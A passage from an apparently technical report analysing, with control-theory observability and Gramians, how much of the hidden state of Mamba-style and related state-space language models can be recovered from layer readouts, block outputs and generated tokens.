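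Recovering the state can amplify errors by the square root in the last column. A 32-bit number has a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying that by 3 × 10¹¹ gives an error more than ten thousand times the size of the state. Sampling the outputs more often averages out some of the noise, but shortening the step from 0.1 to 0.001 improves the estimate only about tenfold.

A better fixed C doesn't solve the problem either, because it only rescales the modes. Even the best choice leaves the condition number of W above 10²⁰. W is so ill-conditioned because decaying exponentials with nearby rates have very similar shapes. Modes with rates 15 and 16 both decay to almost nothing before the 7 percent difference between their rates becomes noticeable, and a mixture of the other modes can approximate whatever difference there is between them.

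Other real decay factors can do better over a long run of outputs if their rates are spread widely enough, but not if the observer has just one output per mode. In that case OOᵀ is a positive definite Hankel matrix, one whose entries depend only on the sum of the row and column numbers. *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure* (Beckermann and Townsend, 2016) cites Beckermann's earlier proof that the condition number of such a matrix is at least 3.21ⁿ⁻¹/(16n). The condition number of O is the square root of that of OOᵀ, so for 16 real modes and 16 outputs it is at least about 390 for any decay factors and any C. The paper's own bounds show why extra modes add so little. A Vandermonde matrix built from n real numbers can be approximated to relative accuracy ε by a matrix whose rank grows only like log n times log(1/ε).

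With N = 16, these are the starting rates in Mamba's text version, because Gu and Dao use S4D-Real as their default. But the calculation assumes a fixed step size and read vector. In Mamba, both depend on the token, which can make the modes easier or harder to separate.

Computing these numbers in double precision can give wrong results. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) notes that a 13 × 13 Hilbert matrix, with a condition number around 10¹⁷, is enough to destroy all 16 digits of precision. For larger matrices, software also underestimates the condition number itself. According to *Solving ill-conditioned linear algebraic systems by the dynamical systems method (DSM)* (2007), MATLAB's standard function gives about 10²⁰ for every Hilbert matrix from size 20 up, while the true value at size 100 is about 10¹⁵⁰. Using an exact formula or extra digits of precision avoids the problem.

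### Oscillating modes are easier to separate

S4D-Lin's modes all decay at the same rate, which might seem to make them harder to tell apart, but they oscillate at different frequencies. Without decay they would be ideal. Solozabal and colleagues consider this case with a step size of 2/τ, where τ is a whole number larger than the number of modes. The columns of V are then part of a discrete Fourier transform. Over τ outputs they are exactly orthogonal, so the condition number is 1. (The published proof sums over τ + 1 outputs, which spoils the orthogonality slightly.)

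Putting the decay back worsens the conditioning only slightly. With C all ones, the output after the inputs stop is exp(−t/2) times a Fourier series that repeats every 2 units of time. Over one period, the energy of the series alone depends only on the total size of the modes. The decay multiplies the energy at each moment by exp(−t), and this weight varies by a factor of at most e² within a period. The eigenvalues of W therefore differ by a factor of at most e², and the condition number of O is at most e, about 2.7. This holds for any number of modes, provided we include both members of each conjugate pair and count mode 0 once.

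The bound assumes that Δ is small enough that the modes don't fold onto one another. S4D's random C also makes some modes fainter than others, which typically worsens the condition number about tenfold for 32 modes. Even so, an observer with outputs accurate to 1 percent could usefully estimate the whole state of such a channel. Even 32-bit accuracy isn't enough to do this for a channel with 16 real modes and a fixed C.

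Designers choose between these initialisations for accuracy, and the best choice depends on the data. Gu and colleagues found that S4D-Real was 5 percentage points less accurate than S4D-Inv on images fed in as sequences and 10 points less accurate on speech. Gu and Dao found that real modes worked well on all but one of their tasks, and suggested that complex numbers help with continuous signals such as audio but not with discrete data such as text. The models that most interest language researchers therefore use real modes, which are harder to recover.

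### What decay erases and what it corrects

Decay also makes old states harder to recover more simply, by shrinking them before they are observed. If the observer wants the state at step 0 but has outputs only from step 100 onward, a mode with decay factor 0.9 has already shrunk by a factor of about 38,000. Working back from one output multiplies its error by the same amount, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of nearly 380. In general, a delay of d steps replaces the Gramian W with (Aᵈ)ᵀ W Aᵈ. For the fastest mode of a freshly initialised Mamba channel with Δ fixed at 0.1, ten tokens reduce that mode's content to about one ten-millionth of its original size, roughly the relative precision of a 32-bit floating-point number.

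The same decay helps when recovering the current state. If a copy of the layer starts from zero and runs on the recent inputs, its state converges to the original's without using the outputs. A layer whose modes all decay is therefore detectable even if it fails the rank test.

This convergence makes most of the ill-conditioned 16-mode calculation unnecessary. Suppose a log begins in the middle of a text, and a channel has decay rates from 1 to 16 and a fixed step size of 0.01. After 300 tokens, a copy started from zero has 5 percent of its original error left in the slowest mode, 0.25 percent in the next and about 0.01 percent or less in the others. In practice, only the slowest mode's error still has to be estimated, and the outputs determine it well because the other modes' errors now barely affect them. The large condition number still matters for recovering the state at the start of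 the log, for example to find out what the missing text had left there.

In S4D-Lin, by contrast, all modes decay at rate 1/2, so at a step size of 0.001 the copy needs about 9,200 steps to reduce its error to 1 percent. That is more than half the length of the one-second, 16,000-sample speech recordings on which researchers test these models. Over shorter stretches, the outputs help recover the state because S4D-Lin is well conditioned.

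The convergence argument also applies to layers that aren't diagonal. Andrieu and colleagues study continuous-time recurrent models, including nonlinear ones, that satisfy a condition called contraction. They prove that two copies of such a model given the same inputs approach each other at least as fast as exp(−κt), where κ is an adjustable gain that speeds up the whole model. For a linear layer, their condition is that A + Aᵀ + 2I has no positive eigenvalues. The original S4's starting matrix satisfies a weaker condition, that A + Aᵀ + I has no positive eigenvalues, because A + Aᵀ equals −I minus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. This halves the guaranteed rate, so its copies converge at least as fast as exp(−t/2). Andrieu and colleagues also trained ordinary gated recurrent networks to estimate the state of a mobile robot, and report that the networks became contracting even though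 training didn't require it. This result comes from one task, so it only hints at what training does in general.

The copy converges to the true state only if every mode decays. S4D can guarantee this by forcing the real part of A to be negative. An earlier diagonal model called DSS leaves the real part unconstrained. Gu and colleagues found that this was sometimes slightly more accurate, but they recommend the constraint for stability. If training gives a mode a positive real part, any initial error in that mode grows as the copy runs.

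In a deep model, the copy also needs the right inputs at every layer, but the tokens supply them only for the first. Higher layers receive the outputs of the layers below, which are wrong until those layers have converged. If all the layers forget, the errors still die out from the bottom layer up, but the top of a large stack can take noticeably longer to settle than any one layer's decay rate suggests.

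## What changes when the matrices depend on the input, as in Mamba?

A Mamba layer computes its step size Δ_t, write vector B_t and read vector C_t from the current token's representation and, through the short convolution, from the few tokens before it. It does not use its own hidden state to compute them. For an observer who knows the layer's inputs, all three are known quantities, so the readout is exactly linear in the starting state, as it is in S4, although the matrices change from step to step. Bhattacharya calls such a layer "linear time-varying along each realized trajectory", and Menezes and Kyrillidis classify Mamba-2 the same way.

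This holds for one layer at a time, assuming the observer knows the layer's inputs. In a stack, an observer who doesn't know the lower layers' states has only inexact estimates of the higher layers' inputs, as before. Because the matrices now depend on those inputs, the observer's estimates of the higher layers' matrices are inexact too.

### The test for a window of tokens

Let h_0 be the state that the missing text left behind, just before the first token in the log. (This is one step earlier than in the equations for a fixed layer, because the first token's decay can now matter a great deal.) Write A_t for the step-by-step transition at token t. After subtracting everything that the known inputs contributed, the observer has

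ỹ_t = C_t A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_1 h_0

Over a window of T tokens, these equations stack up into

O = [C_1 A_1; C_2 A_2 A_1; …; C_T A_T ⋯ A_1]

and the Gramian is

W = OᵀO = Σ_t (A_t ⋯ A_1)ᵀ C_tᵀ C_t (A_t ⋯ A_1)

The outputs determine h_0 exactly when the columns of O are linearly independent, or equivalently when W is invertible. *Controllability, Observability, Realizability, and Stability of Dynamic Linear Systems* (2009) proves the Gramian condition for time-varying systems. *Detectability via observability in a nonuniform framework* (2025) points out that the older rank test, built from powers of A, doesn't extend directly to time-varying systems, but the Gramian test does.

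When the matrices depend on the input, the Cayley–Hamilton theorem no longer limits how many outputs can add new information about the hidden state. A direction in the state can have no effect on the output for a thousand tokens, then affect it when the read vector changes.

Observability now depends on the prompt too, so a selective layer can pass the test on one text and fail it on another. *Non-uniform Observability for Moving Horizon Estimation* (2021) defines a universal input as one under which any two different starting states eventually produce different outputs, and calls a system uniformly observable if every input is universal. Many systems are not uniformly observable. *Output feedback stabilization of non-uniformly observable systems* (2022) studies systems that become unobservable under some bounded input, and in *State Estimation for a Class of Linear Systems with Quadratic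 Output* (2020), an input of zero makes the system unobservable.

There is some reason to expect failures to be rare. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024) cites a theorem by Sussmann that applies to systems built from analytic functions (smooth functions that equal their own power series). Under this theorem, a single input can distinguish every pair of states that any input can distinguish, and in a precise sense most inputs do. The theorem concerns continuous time, but a similar argument works for a Mamba layer if its input vectors can take any real values. The determinant of W is then an analytic function of the inputs, so it is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. However, real tokens come from a finite vocabulary, and text contains special cases such as long runs of one repeated token.

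A positive determinant also doesn't show how accurately the state can be recovered. Kalman's stronger condition, uniform complete observability, requires that for some fixed window length, all the eigenvalues of W stay between the same two positive bounds wherever the window starts. *Uniform Detectability of Linear Time Varying Systems with Exponential Dichotomy* (2020) defines this condition and notes that it guarantees detectability. Control theorists are still looking for easier ways to check it. *Uniform observability criteria for linear time-varying systems* (2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for two structured classes of systems and describes earlier criteria that tolerate a temporary loss of rank. Mamba's design doesn't enforce a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues.

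### In Mamba-2, only the read vectors count

The state of a Mamba-2 head is a matrix with one row per channel, and every row has the same decays and the same read vectors. For one row h of the starting state, the equations reduce to

ỹ_t = p_t (C_t · h),  with p_t = a_1 a_2 ⋯ a_t

Each p_t is positive, so multiplying a row of O by it doesn't change the rank. The rank of O is therefore the number of dimensions that the read vectors C_1, …, C_T span.

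If the read vector never changes, every row of O is a multiple of the same vector, so O has rank 1 and the outputs carry no information about N − 1 of the N directions. For a state with 64 rows of N = 128 numbers, the observer learns only 64 weighted sums of the 8,192 numbers, however long the log is. Letting the decay vary with the token doesn't help, because a_t shrinks all directions equally. This is the equal-decay failure described earlier, with 128 modes instead of two. It happens in a model's first layer when the text repeats one token, because the layer's input, and therefore its read vector, stops changing once the convolution window contains only that token.

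The whole state is recoverable only if the read vectors span all N dimensions. Each token supplies one reading per row of the state, so recovery with N = 128 requires at least 128 tokens. Menezes and Kyrillidis count 6,144 state channels in the 48-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, or 128 per layer. This means all 64 heads in a layer share the same read vectors, so in any given window either all of them are observable or none is.

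Suppose N = 2, the row is (2, 1), and each token keeps 90 percent of the state. The first reading is then multiplied by 0.9 and the second by 0.81.

| Read vectors | Outputs | What the observer can recover | Effect of an error of 0.01 in the second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) then (0, 1) | 1.8, 0.81 | both numbers | second number off by 0.012 |
| (1, 0) then (2, 0) | 1.8, 3.24 | only the first number | second number still unknown |
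| (1, 0) then (1, 0.01) | 1.8, 1.6281 | both numbers, in theory | second number off by 1.2 |

Two perpendicular read vectors give the observer two separate facts about the row. If the vectors are parallel, the second adds no information, and a third token with read vector (0, 1) would complete the recovery. Nearly parallel vectors pass the rank test, but the observer has to calculate the second number from a tiny difference between two large readings.

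A linear probe on a row computes a weighted sum of its entries. The outputs determine that sum exactly when the weights are a linear combination of the read vectors in the window. An observer who can choose the next tokens could therefore look for tokens whose read vectors point in the missing directions.

Shang and colleagues describe how Mamba-2 passes C_t through an activation function called SiLU, which probably makes widely spread read vectors harder to get. SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28, so C_t can have large positive entries but not large negative ones, and two read vectors with many large entries in common will overlap. How widely the read vectors of trained models spread has to be measured, as discussed below.

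### Late readings are faint

The Gramian of a Mamba-2 row is

W = Σ_t p_t² C_t C_tᵀ

Decay doesn't affect the rank, but it strongly affects accuracy. If 95 percent of the state remains after each token, the initial content has shrunk to 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.0014, of its original size by the 128th reading. Its weight in the Gramian is the square of that, about two millionths.

The next table assumes an ideal case in which 128 perpendicular read vectors of length 1 repeat in a cycle. The last column shows the typical error in the direction the layer reads last if every output has an error of 0.01.

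| Decay factor per token | Content left after 128 tokens | Error in the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0000014 | 7,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.0014 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.035 |
| 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.005 |

Rearranging the read vectors can't make the state of the faster heads easy to recover accurately. For any sequence of read vectors, some direction is perpendicular to the first 127, so all the information about it comes from the 128th reading onward. With unit-length read vectors and a decay factor of 0.95, errors in the worst direction are therefore amplified by a factor of at least about 220, even with an endless log. Longer read vectors at later tokens could offset some of the decay, but their length would have to grow very quickly.

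Limited numerical precision also makes the old state harder to recover. Rounding to bfloat16 changes an output by up to 0.4 percent. If newer content keeps the outputs at their usual size, the 0.14 percent of the old state that remains after 128 tokens is smaller than this rounding error.

Decay again helps the observer recover the current state. In the 0.95 row of the table, it multiplies the old state's error of 7.1 by 0.0014, leaving an error of 0.01 in the current state.

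Both teams that shrank Mamba-2 states replaced W with something easier to compute. Menezes and Kyrillidis keep only the term for the current read vector at each position, arguing that later terms shrink exponentially. Shang and colleagues average C_t C_tᵀ over 4,096 tokens of sample text. If the read vectors are equally long, the current term makes up about a tenth of the total at a decay factor of 0.95, but only 0.2 percent at 0.999, so the argument from decay is weak for the heads with the longest memory. Averaging over many positions corrects much of this problem. But the average describes the sample text as a whole, and the read vectors in a single window may span far fewer directions.

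### Mamba-1 has two ways to separate its modes

In a Mamba-1 channel, each mode has its own decay rate A_i. If S_t = Δ_1 + … + Δ_t is the sum of the step sizes so far, the entry of O for token t and mode i is

O_{t,i} = C_{t,i} exp(A_i S_t)

S_t plays the role of time. The modes decay along fixed curves as S_t increases, and the tokens determine the points at which the layer samples those curves.

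Unlike a Mamba-2 layer, this layer can be observable even when the read vector C is the same at every token. If the 16 rates are all different and no entry of C is zero, a nonzero state could produce zero output at every token only if a weighted sum of 16 different exponentials were zero at each reading. Such a sum can be zero at no more than 15 different times. Because step sizes are always positive, each reading happens at a different time, so 16 tokens are enough for full rank whatever the step sizes are.

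Full rank doesn't make recovery practical, because the decay curves are as alike as in a fixed layer, and uneven step sizes only change where the observer samples them. Changing the read vector C between tokens can help far more. For the two slow modes from before, with decay factors 0.99 and 0.98, reading (1, 1) twice gives a condition number of about 390, but reading (1, 1) and then (1, −1) gives 1.02. With 16 modes, rates from 1 to 16 and a step size of 0.001, a layer that read one mode per token, from slowest to fastest, would have a condition number of about 1.3. A trained layer is unlikely to read its modes this way, but the example shows that the huge condition numbers for 16 real modes came from keeping C fixed.

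A changing read vector can also make the state harder to recover. If the two-mode layer reads (1, 1) and then (0.98, 0.99), the second read vector exactly cancels the difference in decay between the modes. The two rows of O are then parallel, so the second output adds no information about the state. If the read vector had stayed at (1, 1), the two outputs would have been enough to recover the state.

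Because each channel has its own step sizes, the same text can leave one channel's state easy to recover and another's difficult.

### Near-resets and long holds

A large Δ_t nearly erases the old state, but in Mamba-1 the amount erased varies greatly across modes. With decay rates from 1 to 16, Δ_t = 2 leaves 14 percent of the slowest mode's content and about one part in 10¹⁴ of the fastest mode's. In Mamba-2, the same step shrinks a head's entire state by the same factor, while other heads may keep their content.

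In exact arithmetic, this is never a complete reset. An exponential is always positive, so A_t is always invertible and no token can lower the rank by erasing something. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding can erase the old content. At a step size of 17, a mode with A_i = −1 keeps about four parts in 100 million of its previous value, which is rounded away when added to new content of ordinary size.

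Outputs after a near-reset contain almost nothing about the text before it, so the old state has to be recovered from earlier outputs. The current state becomes easy to recover because it depends almost entirely on known inputs. One token with a step size of 5 brings a copy of the model started from a zero state as close to the true state as a freshly initialised Mamba can need 4,600 tokens to get.

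Recovery is harder when Δ_t stays close to zero, because the state then neither fades nor takes in much new content. If the read vectors are also orthogonal to some direction during that time, a Mamba-2 head can carry content along that direction for thousands of tokens without it affecting the readout. A later token whose read vector points in that direction would then make the content appear in the readout at nearly full strength. Until that token arrives, an observer can't recover this part of the state by waiting or by rerunning the model on the visible text.

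### Gated DeltaNet can erase a direction

The recurrent layers in Alibaba's Qwen models use a different transition. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, wanted a layer that could forget one association without weakening the rest, which Mamba-2's uniform decay can't do. In this report's notation for the state, their update is

H_t = α_t H_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

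y_t = H_t q_t

Here k_t is the write vector, scaled to length 1; v_t is the content to store; and q_t is the read vector. The numbers α_t and β_t lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the token. The transition multiplies the state by α_t(1 − β_t) along k_t and by α_t in every perpendicular direction.

Suppose a row is (2, 1), with k = (1, 0), new content 5 and no general decay (α = 1). With β = 0.9, the row becomes (4.7, 1), and 0.2 of the 4.7 comes from the old 2. With β = 1, it becomes (5, 1), and no later output depends on the first number's old value.

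When β_t is exactly 1, erasure is complete and the transition is not invertible, unlike a Mamba transition, which always is. In the published design β_t only approaches 1, but if the layer computes it in bfloat16, anything above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. Yang and colleagues also mention a variant in which β_t can range up to 2, to give the layer negative eigenvalues, which puts complete erasure in the middle of the range.

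Erasure can make a state constructible but not observable, whereas in Mamba the two properties always occur together. After erasure, the observer can never recover the old 2 from later outputs, but it can determine that the current value is 5 because the token supplied it.

In another respect, this layer's state is easier to recover. A frozen read vector limits Mamba-2 to rank 1, but here each transition changes which part of the original state the output depends on. Let q = (1, 0), k = (0.6, 0.8), β = 0.5 and α = 1 at every token. The first output depends on the original row's dot product with (0.82, −0.24), and the second on its dot product with (0.73, −0.36). These vectors point in different directions, so the two outputs are enough to recover both numbers in the row. With a larger state, repeating one token gives at most rank 2, because every such vector is a combination of q and k. If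 the write vectors vary, the outputs can eventually determine the whole state, even with a frozen read vector.

Young uses the same structure to predict what happens after an edit to the state. The edited and unedited states receive identical writes, which cancel when we subtract one from the other, so only the later transitions change the difference. If the difference is nearly perpendicular to the later write vectors, the transitions erase almost none of it, and we can calculate how much survives from the product of the α values.

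Recall tests show how these rules affect what a model can still use. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could recall one item hidden in a long text. They compared Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet with plain DeltaNet, which erases selectively but has no general decay.

| Test | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 30.4% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
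| Real essays, 4,000 tokens | 56.2% | 18.6% | 92.2% |

They attribute Mamba-2's low score on the filler to decay that is too fast, and DeltaNet's low score on the essays to old content accumulating until the items become hard to distinguish. A state with N columns can store at most N associations with perpendicular write vectors. Beyond that, the associations start to interfere with each other. These scores depend on the text output, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the item was missing from the readout. The rest of the model may have failed to use it.

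### Mamba-3 rotates the state and reads it more often

Mamba-3 addresses the rank-1 problem in a different way, although its designers had other reasons for the change. It keeps Mamba-2's single decay number but also rotates the state, two numbers at a time, by angles that depend on the token:

h_t = a_t R_t h_{t−1} + (new input),  y_t = C_t · h_t

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this layer gives the same outputs as a layer with no rotation whose read vectors are R_1ᵀ ⋯ R_tᵀ C_t and whose write vectors are rotated to match. The spanning condition for Mamba-2 therefore applies unchanged to these rotated read vectors.

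With N = 2, C frozen at (1, 0) and a quarter turn at every token, the rotated read vectors are (0, −1), (−1, 0) and so on, and two tokens are enough to recover the whole row. With 64 pairs of numbers and one token repeated forever, the state is still observable if C reads every pair, no two pairs turn by equal or opposite angles, and no pair turns by zero or a half turn. All the modes then share one decay rate and differ only in frequency, much like those of S4D-Lin, whose state was comparatively easy to recover. As with S4D-Lin, recovery would be less accurate if the angles were close together.

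Fixed angles are enough for observability, but Mamba-3's designers made the angles depend on the input so that the layer could track things such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) reports a scaled accuracy of 100 percent on this task for Mamba-3, and 4 percent for both Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 with fixed angles. The fixed-angle version did no better than Mamba-2 on the task, even though it can avoid Mamba-2's rank limit.

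Rotation also makes a direction in the state harder to interpret. Liang and Song removed the rotations from the read vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the last 100 tokens of 64,000-token texts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21 to 251. Removing the rotations from both the read and the write vectors raised it only to 43, so much of the damage came from the mismatch between unrotated read vectors and rotated write vectors. If a program stores the state in the rotation-free form, the same content ends up in different directions depending on how far the layer had rotated when the content was written, and a linear probe on the stored state would have to account for this.

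Two smaller changes in Mamba-3 also affect an observer's calculations. Each step adds part of the previous token's input, so the token just before the log begins contributes one more unknown. The observer can avoid this by recovering the state just after the first logged token instead. The layer also adds a learned constant vector to each head's read vector. Its entries all start at one, which initially pulls the read vectors towards a common direction before the rotations spread them out again. Each head learns its own constants, so the observer has to check the spanning condition separately for each head.

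The largest gain comes from a variant that reads each row four times per token, with four different read vectors. Lahoti and colleagues introduced it to use hardware that otherwise sits idle while the state loads from memory. For N = 128, it cuts the minimum from 128 tokens to 32. At a decay factor of 0.95, the content shrinks to 19 percent of its original size over 32 tokens, compared with 0.14 percent over 128. The variant also matches Mamba-2's perplexity with N = 64, where 16 tokens could be enough. But the head multiplies the four readings by gates and merges them into one before output, so an observer needs access to the layer readout to get all four.

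## What is lost between the layer's readout and the text?

In the previous sections, the observer could read y_t directly. An observer who has only the text sees the tokens chosen after a gate, a projection and the later layers have transformed y_t. Mamba-2 also normalises y_t.

### The gate

A Mamba block uses its input to compute a vector z_t with one entry per channel. It then multiplies each channel's readout by a gate, the matching entry of SiLU(z_t), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since z_t doesn't depend on the layer's own hidden state, an observer who knows the block's input can calculate the gate and divide by it.

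Dividing by a small gate value magnifies errors, though. At z = 3 the gate is 2.86, so an error of 0.01 in the gated value becomes an error of 0.0035 in the readout. At z = −10 the gate is −0.00045, and the same error becomes 22. At z = 0 the gate is zero, so the channel's readout can't be recovered for that token. The channel still holds its state, however, and a later token may open the gate before the content has decayed.

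In the Gramian, the gate multiplies the weight of each reading by its square. For one row of a Mamba-2 state, with gate g_t,

W = Σ_t g_t² p_t² C_t C_tᵀ

The rows of a head share their decays and read vectors, but each row has its own gate, so after gating one row may have many usable readings while another has almost none.

### The projection

The block's output projection then mixes the gated channels and halves their number. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, it turns 1,536 channels into 768 numbers, according to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. At any one token, at least 768 independent combinations of channels therefore have no effect on the block output, so a single step can't determine the readout, let alone the state, which has 16 numbers per channel.

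Outputs from several steps may reveal more of the state than a single output does. Suppose two channels have one mode each, both with decay 0.9, and a projection adds them. If the states are 2 and 1 and both gates stay at 1, the first two outputs are 2.7 and 2.43, and the observer learns only that the states sum to 3. If the second channel's gate falls to 0.5 at the second token, the second output is 2.025, and the two equations have a single solution, 2 and 1. A changing gate can therefore help the observer, because it changes which combinations of states the projection discards.

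Ignoring normalisation, if every head in a Mamba-2 layer had the same decay and no gate ever changed, the projection would discard the same combinations at every token, so at least half of the layer's state would never affect the block output. In practice, heads have different decays and the gates depend on the token, but heads with similar decays and gating will still be hard to tell apart.

A layer of the 130-million-parameter Mamba has 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 state numbers, and its block outputs 768 numbers per token, so recovering the state from that output takes at least 24,576 / 768 = 32 tokens. In general the minimum is 2N tokens, twice the minimum at the readout, or 256 tokens for Mamba-2 with N = 128.

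Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee recovery, because the read vectors still have to span all N dimensions and the old content keeps fading while the observer waits. At a decay factor of 0.95, two millionths of it remain after 256 tokens.

### Normalisation

Dao and Gu found that larger models tended to become unstable, so they added a normalisation between Mamba-2's gate and its projection. It divides the gated readouts in a group of channels by their root mean square, which removes the group's overall scale. For two channels with gated readouts (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13), which is also the result for readouts of (6, 8).

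The size of the starting state can still affect the readout after normalisation. Suppose the starting state contributes (2, 4) to the readout and the current token contributes (1, 0), making (3, 4). Doubling the starting state gives (5, 8). The ratio between the channels changes, so the normalised result does too. Because the input is known, its contribution provides a scale for comparison. The size of the starting state is lost completely only if nothing else contributes to the readout.

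Normalisation also removes the exact linearity that made the earlier analysis simple. In Mamba-1, the block output is linear in the starting state if the input is known, because the gates are then known numbers and the projection is linear. In Mamba-2, each output depends on one readout divided by the overall size of all the readouts. Bhattacharya can split a Mamba-1 channel's output into exact contributions from each mode even after the gate, but in Mamba-2 the split is exact only before the normalisation.

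### Later layers

If the first layer's state is unknown, the second layer's input and matrices are partly unknown too, and the second layer multiplies them together. For example, the part of its readout that comes from the current token is Δ_t (C_t · B_t) x_t, and all four factors depend on the first layer's unknown state. Doubling that state therefore doesn't double the change in the final output.

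The rank test still works for small changes in the state. The observer replaces O with the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the state. If this matrix has full column rank, the system is locally observable, meaning that the outputs distinguish the true state from all nearby ones. Two states that are far apart could still produce the same outputs.

The counting bound also still holds, because any continuous function from a space to one of lower dimension must give some different points the same value. Suppose an observer sees only the 768 numbers that the small Mamba's last layer outputs for each token, and wants to recover the states of all 24 layers. Those states contain 589,824 numbers, so recovery takes at least 768 tokens.

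### When does a nonlinear output preserve observability?

Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* that a single layer, made of a time-invariant linear recurrence followed by a nonlinear function, is locally observable if the recurrence is observable and the function is bi-Lipschitz. A function is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants μ and ν such that the distance between any two outputs is at least μ times and at most ν times the distance between the corresponding inputs. Such a function can stretch or shrink the differences between inputs, but it can't remove them.

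The proof compares Gramians. In every direction, the nonlinear layer's output energy is at least μ² times that of the linear recurrence, so it can't be zero if the recurrence is observable. When errors are small, the typical error in each direction therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/μ, which is tenfold if μ is 0.1. The same argument works for a selective layer with known inputs, because it applies separately to each term of the Gramian.

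Zakwan and colleagues assume that the function is bi-Lipschitz, and point out that designers can check this after training or build it into the network. They tested their method on a model of an electric motor. Most of the components of a language model don't meet the condition:

| Component | What it does | Bi-Lipschitz? |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, with known input | Multiplies each channel by a known number | Only if the gates stay away from zero |
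| Mamba-2's normalisation | Removes overall scale | No |
| Output projection | Turns 2d numbers into d | No |
| Adding the block's known input | Shifts the output by a known amount | Yes |
| SiLU applied to an unknown value | Gives about −0.19 for both −0.5 and −2.5 | No |
| Choice of a token | Gives the same token for many different scores | No |

The projection alone prevents any standard Mamba block from satisfying the condition. The blocks may still be observable, because the condition requires every step to preserve the whole readout, which is much more than recovering the state requires. In the two-channel example, the projection fails the condition at both steps, but two outputs are enough to recover the state.

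Later layers may preserve more than the table suggests, because each block adds its output to the running representation instead of replacing it. If changing a block's input changes its output by at most half as much, the distance between any two representations after the addition is 0.5 to 1.5 times the distance before it. Mamba's design doesn't enforce this limit, however, and a trained block may well exceed it.

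### Which directions show in the scores?

In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) measure which hidden directions affect the final scores of trained image classifiers. They treat the layers of a network like steps in time. For each layer, they compute how the ten class scores change with each hidden number, average the resulting Gramian over several hundred images, and count the directions needed to account for 99.99 percent of its total.

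| Network | Layer widths | Directions that show in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 256, 256, 256, 256 | 218, 218, 215, 10 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2048, 1024, 1024, 512 | 765, 923, 501, 10 |

The last count in each row is 10 because a linear map to ten scores can't depend on more than ten directions. Removing the directions that failed the test barely affected accuracy. Accuracy on the digits stayed at 96.6 percent with 661 of 1,024 directions left, and accuracy on the photographs went from 54.45 to 54.52 percent with 2,199 of 4,608 left.

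For any single image, the ten scores respond to small changes in at most ten directions of its hidden state. The count rises to 218 only because those directions differ between images. Each image has its own hidden state, so an observer can't combine readings from different images to recover 218 directions of any one state. A recurrent layer is more favourable in this respect, because the outputs at successive tokens depend on what is left of the same starting state.

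These networks are small and fully connected, and Hamadouche and Hussain stress that the counts depend on the sample of images. A language model has tens of thousands of scores per token, but it computes all of them from one vector of the model's width. For the small Mamba, the full list of scores therefore contains at most 768 independent numbers per token, no more than the last block's output does. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) skips these stages when it equates high observability in Mamba with a state that shows strongly in the scores, because a Gramian built from A and C measures only what reaches the layer's readout.

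### From scores to tokens

Choosing a token discards far more information. The small Mamba has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, according to another Hugging Face configuration, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the states of all 24 layers take up about 18.9 million bits. Identifying an arbitrary setting of those bits would take at least 1.2 million output tokens.

Real text carries less information per token than the maximum, because a token the observer could already predict gives no information about the state. Dao and Gu list a perplexity of 7.33 for a 790-million-parameter Mamba on a standard text collection, or about 2.9 bits per token.

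But if the state started at zero, most settings of those bits never occur, because some sequence of tokens must have produced the state. If the missing text is 100 tokens long, there are at most 50,277¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which take 1,562 bits to tell apart, so 100 tokens of output could in principle be enough to identify the state. The figure of 1.2 million applies to arbitrary states, such as one that someone has edited directly.

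This doesn't give the observer a practical method, because the number of candidate texts has 471 digits. Different missing texts may also lead to the same output, since the differences between the states they leave can fade before they change any token.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely give a transformer different internal vectors at the last token, even though activation functions and normalisation can each map different inputs to the same value. The result is about these vectors, not the tokens the model chooses. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a smooth function of the weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or for almost none, and they rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They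 also show that gradient descent almost surely doesn't lead to weights where the distance is zero. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

Mamba's exponentials, SiLU gates and normalisations are smooth in the same sense, so a similar proof probably works for it. But the result concerns exact arithmetic, and a difference can be nonzero but too small to use. Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding weights or activations to fewer values can give different prompts the same vector. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) therefore uses the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition to measure how far apart the vectors are, and stresses that the guarantee covers only a finite set of prompts up to a fixed length.

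Recovering the prompt is easier with a vector for every position. Nikolaou and colleagues find the first token by trying candidates until one matches the first vector, then move on to the second. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also assumes one vector per position, and identifies efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. A log that starts mid-conversation has no vectors for the missing tokens, so token-by-token matching can't recover them.

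### Observability of language models from their text

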